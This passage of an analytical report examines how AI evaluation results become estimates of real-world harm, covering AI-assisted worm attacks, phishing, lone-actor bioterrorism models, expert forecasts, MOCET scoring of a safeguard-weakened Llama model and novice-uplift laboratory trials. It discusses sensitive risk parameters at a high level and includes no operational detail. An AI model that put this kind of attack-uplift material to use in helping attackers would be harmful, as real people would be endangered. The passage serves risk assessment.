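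These increases are much smaller than the threefold to fivefold rise that respondents gave when asked directly. The rest of the rise must come from judgements that go beyond the trial. Halstead and Righetti point out that an AI model good at writing exploits would probably also be good at writing worms, because both depend on general coding ability. Several respondents also expected such a model to help criminal teams and states. Both assumptions are plausible, but they are also translation factors that the trial would not measure.

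The 25% also has to be converted, because the trial lasts three months and the risk model covers a year. If each hacker could make four independent attempts over the year, 68% would succeed at least once, but if the same people kept failing, the figure would stay at 25%.

The equation also wrongly treats everyone in a class as equally capable. In the trial, 25% means that a quarter of lone professionals can develop an exploit, but the equation treats it as a one-in-four chance that all of them can. The difference matters because there are so many lone professionals that more than one may be willing. An 85% chance that at least one is willing implies an average of about 1.9 willing hackers, if each decides independently. If 2% of hackers can do the whole job (25% × 8%), the chance that at least one hacker is both willing and able is 3.7%, about twice the equation's 1.7%. With the superforecasters'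 values, the equation's result is too low by a factor of about 4.5. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

Their equation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. They expect the added risk to be greatest in the first weeks or months after an AI model's release, because attackers can find flaws faster while users still take time to install patches. For widely used software, they think 90% of patches are installed within half a month to three months. After that, AI might help defenders more, for example by finding flaws before software goes on sale. An annual figure that leaves out this help could therefore be too high.

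### The survey and its two kinds of result

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in expert forecasts. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts responded. In a second wave, in December and January, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts responded. The expert medians in the table come from those four experts, so a single changed answer could change them substantially.

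Respondents read a 16-page briefing based on an early draft of the study, without its estimates. Unlike SaferAI's experts, they had no chance to discuss and revise their answers. Halstead and Righetti chose respondents partly because they were easy to reach, and some had also commented on drafts. Halstead and Righetti then moved several of their own capability estimates towards the survey's. The agreement that exploits are the bottleneck is therefore weaker evidence than if three independent groups had reached it.

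In the risk model, expected annual damage is roughly $1–10 billion above the baseline, counting only the first major attack. The 90% ranges span a factor of 10 to 100 within each group.

The direct estimates of the whole outcome come from the first wave. The table gives the medians, with the baseline probabilities calculated from the published ratios.

| Outcome in 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
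|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage | 12% to 41% (3.5 times) | 5% to 15% (3 times) |
| Expected damage from all worm attacks | $15 billion to $67 billion (4.5 times) | $10 billion to $33 billion (3.3 times) |

The ratios are similar for the experts and the superforecasters, but the dollar amounts differ. Halstead and Righetti derive expected damage of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' baseline probabilities and about $1 billion from the superforecasters'. Multiplying these by the ratios in the first row gives increases of about $6 billion and $2 billion, which fits the risk model. The ratios in the second row give increases of $52 billion and $23 billion.

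The second row includes all attacks in the year, but Halstead and Righetti don't think this explains the gap, since the largest attacks should account for most of the damage. They consider the baselines of $10–15 billion implausible because worms have caused only about $1 billion in damage a year since 2009. The estimate that AI would multiply the risk by three to five is therefore better supported than any dollar amount, though it still depends on a small group of people who had read the same briefing.

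### Claude Mythos and the missing judgement

Claude Mythos shows how hard it is to judge whether a real AI model meets the threshold. Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. It also produced an attack that took full control of computers running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by the user. That attack meets three of the four conditions for an elite exploit, but too few computers run FreeBSD for it to meet the fourth.

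Halstead and Righetti found no single exploit from Mythos that met all four criteria. They also note that the results come from Anthropic itself, whose expert teams had very large computing budgets, so a lone hacker with three months might do much worse. But these were early results and don't show the most that anyone could do with the model.

They concluded that Mythos had not met the threshold, mainly because its release was restricted. Anthropic had at first given it only to about 150 vetted organisations, whereas the risk model assumes by default that anyone can download the AI model and run it without safeguards. But the threshold is worded as a trial result, and researchers could run the trial on an AI model that no criminal can use. Judging what hackers could do with full access is therefore separate from judging how many of them have it. Respondents expected safeguards to hold back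 mainly the less skilled attackers, whose abilities the threshold is about.

Running the trial would test the first judgement, but three months for each of the 40 hackers in the group with AI comes to ten person-years of work. If 10 of the 40 succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 13% to 41%, so the result would not show clearly whether the true rate was above or below 25%. Without a trial, evaluators have to rely on benchmarks and demonstrations, and again need to convert test scores into real-world risk.

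### A Bayesian network for phishing

Most AI companies' thresholds are vaguer than this one. Amazon's refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift", and neither includes a number. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain. They object that many existing thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, and propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network instead.

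A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows from each node to those it influences. Every node has a table with its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it (its parents). The probability of any complete set of values is the product of the matching entries:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

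SaferAI's attack chain has the same form, and each step's parents are the benchmark level and the previous step. A network can also branch, and it allows reasoning against the direction of the arrows. When someone observes the value of one node, they can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the nodes connected to it.

Jackson and colleagues propose to base the node probabilities on benchmarks, red-teaming and other evaluations, and to revise them as new results come in. In a case study on phishing, they break qualitative knowledge about AI and phishing into variables that can be supported with data, then combine these into a risk estimate. The case study covers realistic writing, the targeting of individual victims, automated infrastructure, the volume of attacks, and the use of AI in defence. A test of how well an AI model writes emails covers only the realism of the writing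 and perhaps part of the targeting. They offer the case study as an illustration of the method and don't propose a single definitive threshold.

A small network with invented numbers shows how a test result enters such an estimate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new AI model would really help criminals write more convincing emails. A model that would help passes a red-team test 90% of the time, and one that wouldn't help still passes 30% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it would help:

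0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

Next, criminals adopt the model with a probability of 40% if it is helpful and 10% if it is not. Finally, 5% of recipients give away their password if criminals use a helpful model, compared with 3% otherwise. The expected rate is 3.4% before the test and 3.6% after the model passes. It remains below 5% because the model may still be unhelpful or criminals may not adopt it.

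Now suppose an incident report shows criminals using the model. Adoption is then certain, and the chance that the model is helpful rises to 92%, since criminals are more likely to adopt something that works. The expected rate rises to 4.8%. In this example, the incident report changes the estimate much more than the test did.

Jackson and colleagues describe two such reports from Anthropic in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. SaferAI's curves take only a benchmark level as input, so using these reports would mean asking the experts again, whereas in a network the reports can be used to update the adoption node directly.

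Some numbers in the example are easier to measure than others. Researchers can measure how many recipients give away a password by sending simulated phishing emails to volunteers. They can estimate adoption from incident reports, although these miss attackers who aren't caught. The accuracy of the red-team test, 90% and 30% in the example, is much harder to establish. Measuring it would require a number of AI models already known to help criminals or not, and the test is needed precisely because this is hard to find out. The risk model uses this accuracy to convert a test result into a belief about real attacks, but for now the figures have to come from judgement.

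### Which conversions a reader can check

Readers can inspect most of the inputs to the worm model. Halstead and Righetti give reasons for each of their baseline estimates and have published their data and code, so a reader who thinks 4% is too low for criminal gangs can enter another number and see how the result changes. Readers can also roughly check the baseline against history and the damage estimate against past attacks. They have no similar check for the effect of the assumed trial on other attackers and other tasks, which the calculation above suggests is responsible for most of the uplift. The model also has no step for converting an actual test result to the threshold.

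A Bayesian network can include that conversion as a table of probabilities, which readers can inspect and dispute. However, this requires more judgements. A node with four yes-or-no parents needs 16 probabilities, and few evaluations provide data for all 16 cases. The network's structure is also a judgement, because leaving out an arrow means assuming that one thing has no direct influence on another.

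The two approaches could be combined. A network could estimate the probability that an AI model such as Mythos meets the worm threshold, from evidence that includes the exploits produced with it, the skill of the people who produced them and the safeguards on the released version. If that probability were 30%, and meeting the threshold added $5 billion a year in expected damage, the AI model would add $1.5 billion a year. A reader could trace every step from the evidence to the dollar figure, but checking the 30% would still require trials with real hackers on several AI models.

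## Biological models: from test results to expected harm

Before the worm model, Righetti used an assumed trial result as the starting point for a model of bioterrorism. It covers a single scenario, in which one to five people make and release a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The attack counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Because the model leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon, Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

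### Six parameters from people to deaths

Righetti multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people who have a given level of education and can afford the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory. O is the share of those who could also manage the rest of a real operation. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that the released virus causes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

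Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for three groups. In the table, brackets contain 90% ranges, and the value after an arrow is the estimate with AI. Values without an arrow are the same with or without AI.

| Parameter | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
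| L: laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) → 40% | 1% (0.1–4%) → 11% | 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) → 1% |
| O: operational success | 67% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| R: attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) → 0.06 | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) → 0.02 |
| E: chance of an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| D: deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

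The values with AI apply if AI crosses two thresholds, "AI Lab Coach" and "AI Ops Coach". The Lab Coach threshold is the trial result described earlier, in which AI raises the share of graduates who complete a virology task by 10 percentage points. Righetti imagines a trial with 100 graduates, who have three months and a budget of $100,000. One group uses the best AI models with their refusals switched off, and the other has the internet and AI models from 2023. If the groups are equal in size, an 11% success rate in one group means five or six people, so Righetti also assumes that a second team can replicate the finding.

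The operational threshold comes from a different test, in which graduates with AI spend two weeks designing an attack plan. The threshold is an average score of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory", from judges appointed by the US national security community. In a 2023 RAND study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

Monte Carlo simulation of the six parameters gives these medians and 90% ranges:

| Result | Baseline | Both thresholds crossed |
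|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The figures in the last row are medians, although Righetti calls them expected deaths, which would be means. The means are much higher because a few simulation runs produce very high numbers. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed shape Righetti uses for many of the inputs, the means are about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI. The uplift is still about sevenfold, but the added deaths come to about 50,000 a year, roughly four times the published 12,000.

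Righetti also puts a dollar value on deaths. At $8.75 million per death, a figure in line with US government practice, 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion in harm. He discusses a lower value of $3 million, based partly on data from poorer countries, which would reduce the total to $36 billion.

A third threshold, "Virus Discovery", requires most of the judges to conclude that a virus designed by experts with AI would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. If it is met, Righetti raises E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million to 10 million, which brings the median to 52,000 deaths a year. He bases these increases on his own judgement of what the panel's verdict would mean, not on trial results.

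### How much of the uplift comes from the trial

With the first two thresholds crossed, AI changes only L and R. For the graduates' laboratory success rate, Righetti adds the trial's full 10 points to the baseline. The other changes are his estimates. He doubles the biologists' success rate because an AI model that can teach graduates would probably also help specialists, though less. He raises the rate for other people from 0.1% to 1%. He also doubles R for everyone without a PhD, since more people may try if they are more likely to succeed.

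Multiplying the central values gives an annual chance of an epidemic of 0.16% at baseline and 1.14% with all the changes, close to the simulated results. If only the graduates' laboratory success changes, the chance is 0.47%, so the trial result alone accounts for about a third of the increase. As in the worm model, most of the increase comes from assumptions about things the trial would not measure.

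The operational threshold doesn't change any number. The judges' score isn't in the equation, so an average of 8 would give the same result as an average of 7. Without AI, the few graduates who succeed in the laboratory are probably unusually capable, so they should also do better than average at the rest of the operation. With AI, less capable people get through the laboratory stage, which should lower O, but AI also helps them plan, which should raise it. Righetti assumes that these effects roughly cancel.

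If AI met only the laboratory threshold, O would presumably fall. Righetti estimates O at about 20% for novices in general. Using that value for everyone without a PhD lowers the annual chance from 1.14% to 0.93%, so by this calculation the planning help adds fairly little.

### Evidence for the values

The evidence is best for the number of people. Righetti starts from US degree statistics, adjusts for older graduates' skills and for the share of people who could afford the equipment, and scales the result up to the world. He then compares this estimate with a biosecurity consultancy's private estimates.

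Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He found no public trial of novices and only one explicit estimate, from Rose and colleagues (2024). Their 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled people a 55–75% chance.

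Righetti also used a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which respondents estimated how long attackers would keep trying and how likely they were to succeed after a given time. Combining the answers gave about 11% for biologists and 1% for graduates. As a rough check, he looked at error rates in other technical work, such as surgery, which gave estimates of 13% and 0.02%. His final values of 20% and 1% are a judgement based on all of these estimates.

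Persistence matters because most attackers would give up early. From case studies of terrorist plots and the survey, Righetti concludes that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. Of those who put in at least one month, the share still trying after t months is therefore about

1 / t

This means a third last three months and a twelfth last a year. Data on diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses broadly fit this pattern, although they are weak evidence about terrorists. Under the survey's figures, 85% of successful graduates would be people willing to work for at least six months. An AI model that sped up the work could therefore have a large effect by helping the many people who would otherwise stop sooner.

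There is little direct evidence on willingness, so Righetti compared it with reference classes, or groups of similar past events. Past attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Plots to assassinate US presidents suggest about 0.1 per million people. Survey answers went as high as 100, which Righetti considered unreasonable. He chose 0.03 for graduates and ten times that for biologists, who are more likely to know that such an attack is possible and to expect to succeed.

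Righetti bases the 20% chance of an epidemic largely on private conversations with experts. He multiplies a 40% chance that at least one known virus design would spread well enough, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose one that does, and an 80% chance that the outbreak would then take hold. This gives 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. He estimates deaths from the history of natural epidemics, which provides much more data, although nobody has yet caused an epidemic deliberately in this way.

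Righetti uses the survey's answers as one of the main estimates for laboratory success, a lower bound for operational success and an upper bound for willingness, and gives them little weight for the chance of an epidemic. He has a reason for each choice. For example, the question about operational success covered graduates in general, but the model needs a figure for those who have already succeeded in the laboratory. His own judgement therefore determines the values even for parameters that the 68 respondents estimated.

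### Operational success as a discount

O explicitly allows for the gap between a trial and a real attack. Righetti divides the operation into four tasks: obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. If each task has a 30% chance of failure, a standard figure for unfamiliar and complex work, the chance of completing all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. In a database of attempts by individuals to obtain biological weapons, 10 of 48 (21%) succeeded.

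Righetti then adjusts these figures upwards because people who succeed in the laboratory are likely to be more capable. The size of the adjustment is unclear, since different parts of his report give 26%, 33% and 50% for graduates. The report's summary table also describes O as the share of attackers who are caught or stopped, but the calculations use it as the share who succeed.

With O at 26%, the share of graduates able to complete both the laboratory work and the operation rises from 0.26% to 2.86%. This increase of 2.6 points is about a quarter of the 10-point increase in the trial. AI prevents 10 of 99 failures in the trial, so b in the pass-through formula is 10/99. The pass-through, k, is 0.26, and the discount is 0.74. With O at 50%, the pass-through and the discount are both about 0.50. The discount therefore depends on which of Righetti's figures one uses.

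A lower O reduces the number of deaths that AI adds, but not the uplift ratio. Halving O for every group would halve the risk both with and without AI, so the increase would still be sevenfold. The discount would therefore make no difference to a policy based on the ratio, only to one based on added deaths.

None of the six parameters covers the gap between doing well on a benchmark and succeeding in a laboratory. Righetti's calculation also only partly accounts for persistence. The trial's participants are paid for succeeding and have three months to do it, whereas only about 32% of the attackers in his model would keep trying that long. He adjusts the baseline for L to reflect this, but then adds the trial's full 10 points.

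If AI helped only the people who persist for three months, the graduates' average success rate would rise by 3.2 points. With no other changes, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.26%, not to 0.47%. AI might raise the success rate of people who continued for longer by more than 10 points, which would offset part of the difference.

### Reviewers expected less uplift

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own values in March and April 2025. Righetti reports that their medians were similar to his, though somewhat lower for some results. The ranges overlap, but the experts expected much less uplift than Righetti, who estimated a factor of 7 for both the annual chance of an epidemic and deaths. The experts' median rises from 0.2% to 0.6% for the annual chance of an epidemic, a factor of 3, and from 5,000 to 7,000 for deaths, a factor of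 1.4.

These medians come from only six people, and a ratio of medians may not match the ratio in any one person's answers. Still, the reviewers' comments suggest reasons for lower uplift. One did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Another thought the cost of equipment and materials would still limit the increase. A third left willingness unchanged because raising it seemed too speculative.

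The reviewers had also read Righetti's reasoning in a draft, which probably pulled their answers towards his. One could not see how to estimate operational success separately from laboratory success, because the two were too closely tied. The instructions warned that people who estimate a long chain of probabilities may forget that each one assumes success at all the earlier stages, and so underestimate the overall probability.

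### One forecast for the whole conversion

The survey that Righetti used, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), also contains a direct conversion from AI capability to risk, without the separate parameters. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then to estimate it again assuming that AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026. The experts worked in biosecurity, laboratory biology or both, and 78% had a doctorate.

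The institute asked about 13 capabilities. One was matching the best of five expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of questions about problems in virology experiments. Another was enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a specified virus. The table gives the median expert's answers and ratios calculated from them.

| Condition | Annual risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 |
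| AI matches the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make the virus | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% | 1.3 |

Several other capabilities led to increases of similar size, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. Righetti reads the survey as showing a rise from 0.3% to about 2% for the conditions closest to his own two thresholds.

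Surprisingly, success on a written test raises the forecast slightly more than the assumption that half of non-experts can make a virus, even though the second is much more direct evidence of what attackers could do. The difference may be noise. Respondents may also have thought that an AI model as good as the best virologists would help skilled attackers too, which the result for non-experts doesn't imply. A final probability alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

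The increase for non-experts is also smaller than Righetti's equation would suggest. If the graduates' laboratory success rises by 50 points and nothing else changes, his central values give an increase by a factor of about 11, compared with 4.2 in the survey. This is partly because the survey's 0.3% includes epidemics caused by accidents, states and larger groups. Help for non-experts doesn't affect most of these, so the total rises by a smaller factor.

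A conditional forecast may also be higher than the risk that the tested AI model creates, because it estimates the risk in a world where the test result occurs. If AI had reached a capability by early 2026, progress would have been faster than most respondents expected, and AI models in 2028 would probably be stronger still. The 1.5% can include the risk from those later models.

The 0.3% isn't a baseline without AI either, because respondents gave it without assuming that AI would fail to reach the capability. If q is an expert's probability that AI reaches it in time, their forecasts should satisfy

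0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

where r is the risk if AI doesn't reach it. With q at 10%, r is 0.17%, and the risk with the capability is nine times the risk without it, not five times. The equation also implies that q cannot exceed 20%. It applies to one person's answers and may not hold exactly for a group's medians. By April 2025, however, the Forecasting Research Institute and the research organisation SecureBio had found that an OpenAI model already matched the top team, so an expert who still believed the 1.5% should have adopted it as their overall forecast.

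The medians do not show how widely respondents disagreed about the underlying reasons. In the parts of the survey that Righetti used, estimates of laboratory success differed by several powers of ten. Estimates of willingness ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million graduates per year. Answers about whether anyone could know of a virus design capable of causing an epidemic formed a high cluster and a low cluster. Some respondents in the high cluster pointed to strains that had caused past pandemics, although these would not necessarily spread in the same way today.

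Experts can therefore agree on the final risk but disagree about the conversion. One might think AI makes laboratory success five times as likely without attracting more attackers. Another might think it doubles the chance of laboratory success and makes people two and a half times as likely to try. Both would forecast a fivefold increase in risk, but the second assumes that much less of the test performance carries over to real attackers. The pass-through can't distinguish these views, because even perfect transfer of the AI model's skills would not make an epidemic certain.

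The answers on safeguards do show that access to AI and materials matters a great deal to the experts' forecasts. The experts expected safeguards to remove about 90% of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%. These safeguards include keeping AI models under their developers' control, making it harder to trick the models into giving dangerous help, and requiring DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. But the survey combined the measures, and the supplier checks would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so the 90% doesn't show how much the forecasts depend on access to AI alone.

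### MOCET and the success of written steps

Surveys are slow, and their results apply only to the capabilities in the questions. Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, propose an automatic conversion that works on any AI model's written instructions. They ask the AI model how to make a weapon, divide its answer into steps and predict the probability that each step will succeed. The expected number of casualties per incident is

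MOCET = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × W

where each p is the predicted success of one step and W is the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same weapon. Multiplying by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, gives a yearly total.

Kim and Potluri tested a version of Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B with weakened safeguards. For one biological weapon, the predicted steps gave a 1.18% chance of success. Past attacks caused an average of about 50 casualties, so the score was 0.58 casualties per incident, or 17.5 a year. The yearly figure assumes that every mass murderer would attempt this attack with the AI model's instructions, and the casualty average comes from only six events.

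The predictions come from a method called k-nearest neighbours. A language program turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then finds the 20 most similar texts in a collection with known results and uses those results to predict the new step's chance of success. Kim and Potluri checked the method on exam-style benchmarks, including one about hazardous knowledge, and found that its predictions were significantly higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

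This check shows that the method gives some indication of whether a statement is correct, but correct instructions do not guarantee success in a laboratory. A person can follow a correct instruction badly, lack the right equipment or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. Similarity in meaning is also a crude guide to technical accuracy, since two versions of a step can differ in a single number and still resemble the same 20 texts, even if only one would work.

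Kim and Potluri acknowledge that they assume correct information is enough to estimate risk. In effect, they apply no discount at any step and treat the predicted correctness of the text as the attacker's chance of success. They also assume that attackers don't check facts, ask follow-up questions or choose the best of several answers. An attacker who did these things could succeed more often than the model predicts. The first assumption therefore tends to overstate risk while the second tends to understate it, and without laboratory data nobody knows which error is larger.

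Two people with PhD-level training also rated the instructions. For the biological weapon, they estimated a 16.5% chance of success, 14 times the automatic estimate. Using their figure would raise the yearly total from 17.5 casualties to about 245. For a chemical weapon, they estimated 0.5%, compared with 0.82% from the automatic method. Kim and Potluri see this comparison as indirect support for their method, but the support is weak because the estimates differ 14-fold in one of the two cases. The raters only read the instructions, so even close agreement would not have shown that the steps work.

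### Whether the steps are independent

MOCET multiplies the success probabilities of the steps as if they were independent. But in a laboratory, the same person carries out every step, and someone who is careful at one is likely to be careful at the next. Suppose a task has ten steps, half of the attackers complete each step 95% of the time, and the other half complete each step 65% of the time. The average success rate per step is 80%, and multiplying it across ten steps gives an 11% chance of completing the task. The skilled half complete the task 60% of the time and the others 1%, so the true average is 31%.

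Righetti makes the same point about his rough comparison with surgery, where a surgeon's success in ten operations is a reason to expect success in the eleventh. He accounts for this by raising O for people who have succeeded in the laboratory. MOCET has no such adjustment and also leaves out second attempts at a failed step. Both omissions make the product too low if the individual predictions are right.

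The product also depends on how finely the AI model divides its instructions. If the model replaces one step that has an 80% predicted chance of success with two more detailed steps of 80% each, their combined probability is only 64%. So although the score rises when any step's prediction rises, better instructions can lower it. This weakens Kim and Potluri's claim that MOCET is reliable for comparing safety measures even if its absolute values are only right to within an order of magnitude.

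Kim and Potluri also claim that a 10% deviation in the step probabilities leads to an error of only about 1% in the score. Their derivation concerns the error from replacing different step probabilities with their average. Some steps are above the average and others below it, so most of the deviations cancel. If the method overestimates every step by the same proportion, e, nothing cancels and the product is too high by a factor of

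(1 + e)ⁿ

If each of ten steps is overestimated by 10%, this factor is 2.6. The steps are likely to share such an error if the method systematically counts correct text as successful laboratory work.

MOCET also has no baseline estimate of how likely the same attacker would be to succeed with a textbook or a search engine, so its score can't measure how much risk the AI model adds. The product is above zero whenever every step has some chance of success, however small, so scores above zero don't support Kim and Potluri's conclusion that current open models can meaningfully lower the barriers to an attack. To measure uplift, Kim and Potluri would have to score instructions from other sources in the same way and compare the results.

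### What a new trial result would reveal

The three methods differ most in what someone could learn from new evidence. Suppose a laboratory trial found that AI enabled 5 percentage points more graduates to succeed, instead of the 10 in Righetti's threshold. A reader could put this number into his equation and, with his central values otherwise unchanged, get an annual chance of 0.32%, compared with 0.47% for 10 points. The assumed loss between the trial and a real operation would still be explicit in O, which the reader could also change. The trial would provide no evidence about O, which needs evidence from outside the laboratory, such as tests of how well suppliers' checks work. The equation also couldn't show whether a benchmark would have predicted the 5 points.

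The closest questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey concern 10% and 50% of non-experts. Estimating the risk for 5% would mean extending the line below 10% or asking the experts again. Their new forecasts could account for factors that Righetti's equation leaves out, such as better defences by 2028. But if the forecasts fell, the researchers could not tell whether the experts now expected fewer people to succeed in a laboratory or fewer to try, unless they asked about each separately.

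The same trial would not change a MOCET score, which depends on the text of the instructions and the collection of past results, but it could show whether the assumption of no discount is reasonable. MOCET predicts how likely each step is to succeed, so researchers could have people follow AI instructions for harmless procedures and count how often each step works. If steps with a predicted success rate of 80% worked only 50% of the time, the difference would be a measured discount for written instructions, which neither the survey nor Righetti's equation provides.

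## What trials and attack simulations show about the gap in each domain

A modeller could plausibly discount test performance more in biology than in cyber. An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by itself, on computers much like those in its tests. In biology, a language model can usually only advise a person, who then has to do the work by hand. But justifying the larger discount requires evidence that more performance is lost in a laboratory than on a network. The best available evidence compares benchmark scores with results on longer and more realistic tasks.

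### Virology questions

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark used in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Each question lists several statements, and the answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

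The 94% is a rank, not a score, so it can't serve as b in the pass-through formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 35% for Claude Opus 4 and about 41% for GPT-5, so 0.4 is a reasonable value of b for mid-2025 models. By May 2026, the newest models scored 55–61%.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language. Someone who can ask an AI model such a question has already noticed the problem and described it precisely, which a novice may not be able to do.

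### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can get useful answers out of AI models. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had a scientific background and programming experience, worked on the long tasks, usually one each, with or without AI.

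AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where the novices scored 28%.

The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them. Some of the models' test performance was therefore lost before any laboratory work began, because people asked the wrong questions or failed to recognise the right answers. The size of the loss is uncertain, since only ten people answered the written questions and everyone knew whether they had AI. For one long task, Zhang and colleagues also gave the novices the research paper it was based on, which probably reduced the measured benefit of AI.

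### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps novices with physical laboratory work. Righetti, who built the bioterrorism model, is a co-author. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

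Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together represent much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used safer materials. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task and safety training. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

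The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table gives the rates for each task from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The pass-through calculation uses b = 0.4, the approximate score on the Virology Capabilities Test.

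| Task | With AI | Internet only | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 0.5 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −0.1 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.2 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.1 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | about 0 |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, so the pass-through values are rough. Still, they suggest that a single discount for "biology" may hide large differences between tasks. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

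The results also show that multiplying success rates as if steps were independent can underestimate overall success. Multiplying the rates for the three core tasks gives about 2% with AI and 1% without it, well below the actual 5% and 7%. People who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others, partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus. The multiplied rates also put the AI group ahead, although it actually had one fewer success.

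### Why the trial leaves both small and substantial effects open

There were only nine successes in total, so a few lucky or unlucky participants could have changed the result. The AI group's success rate on the core sequence was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The effect of AI could therefore be anything from cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

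Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, and would miss a tripling about a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

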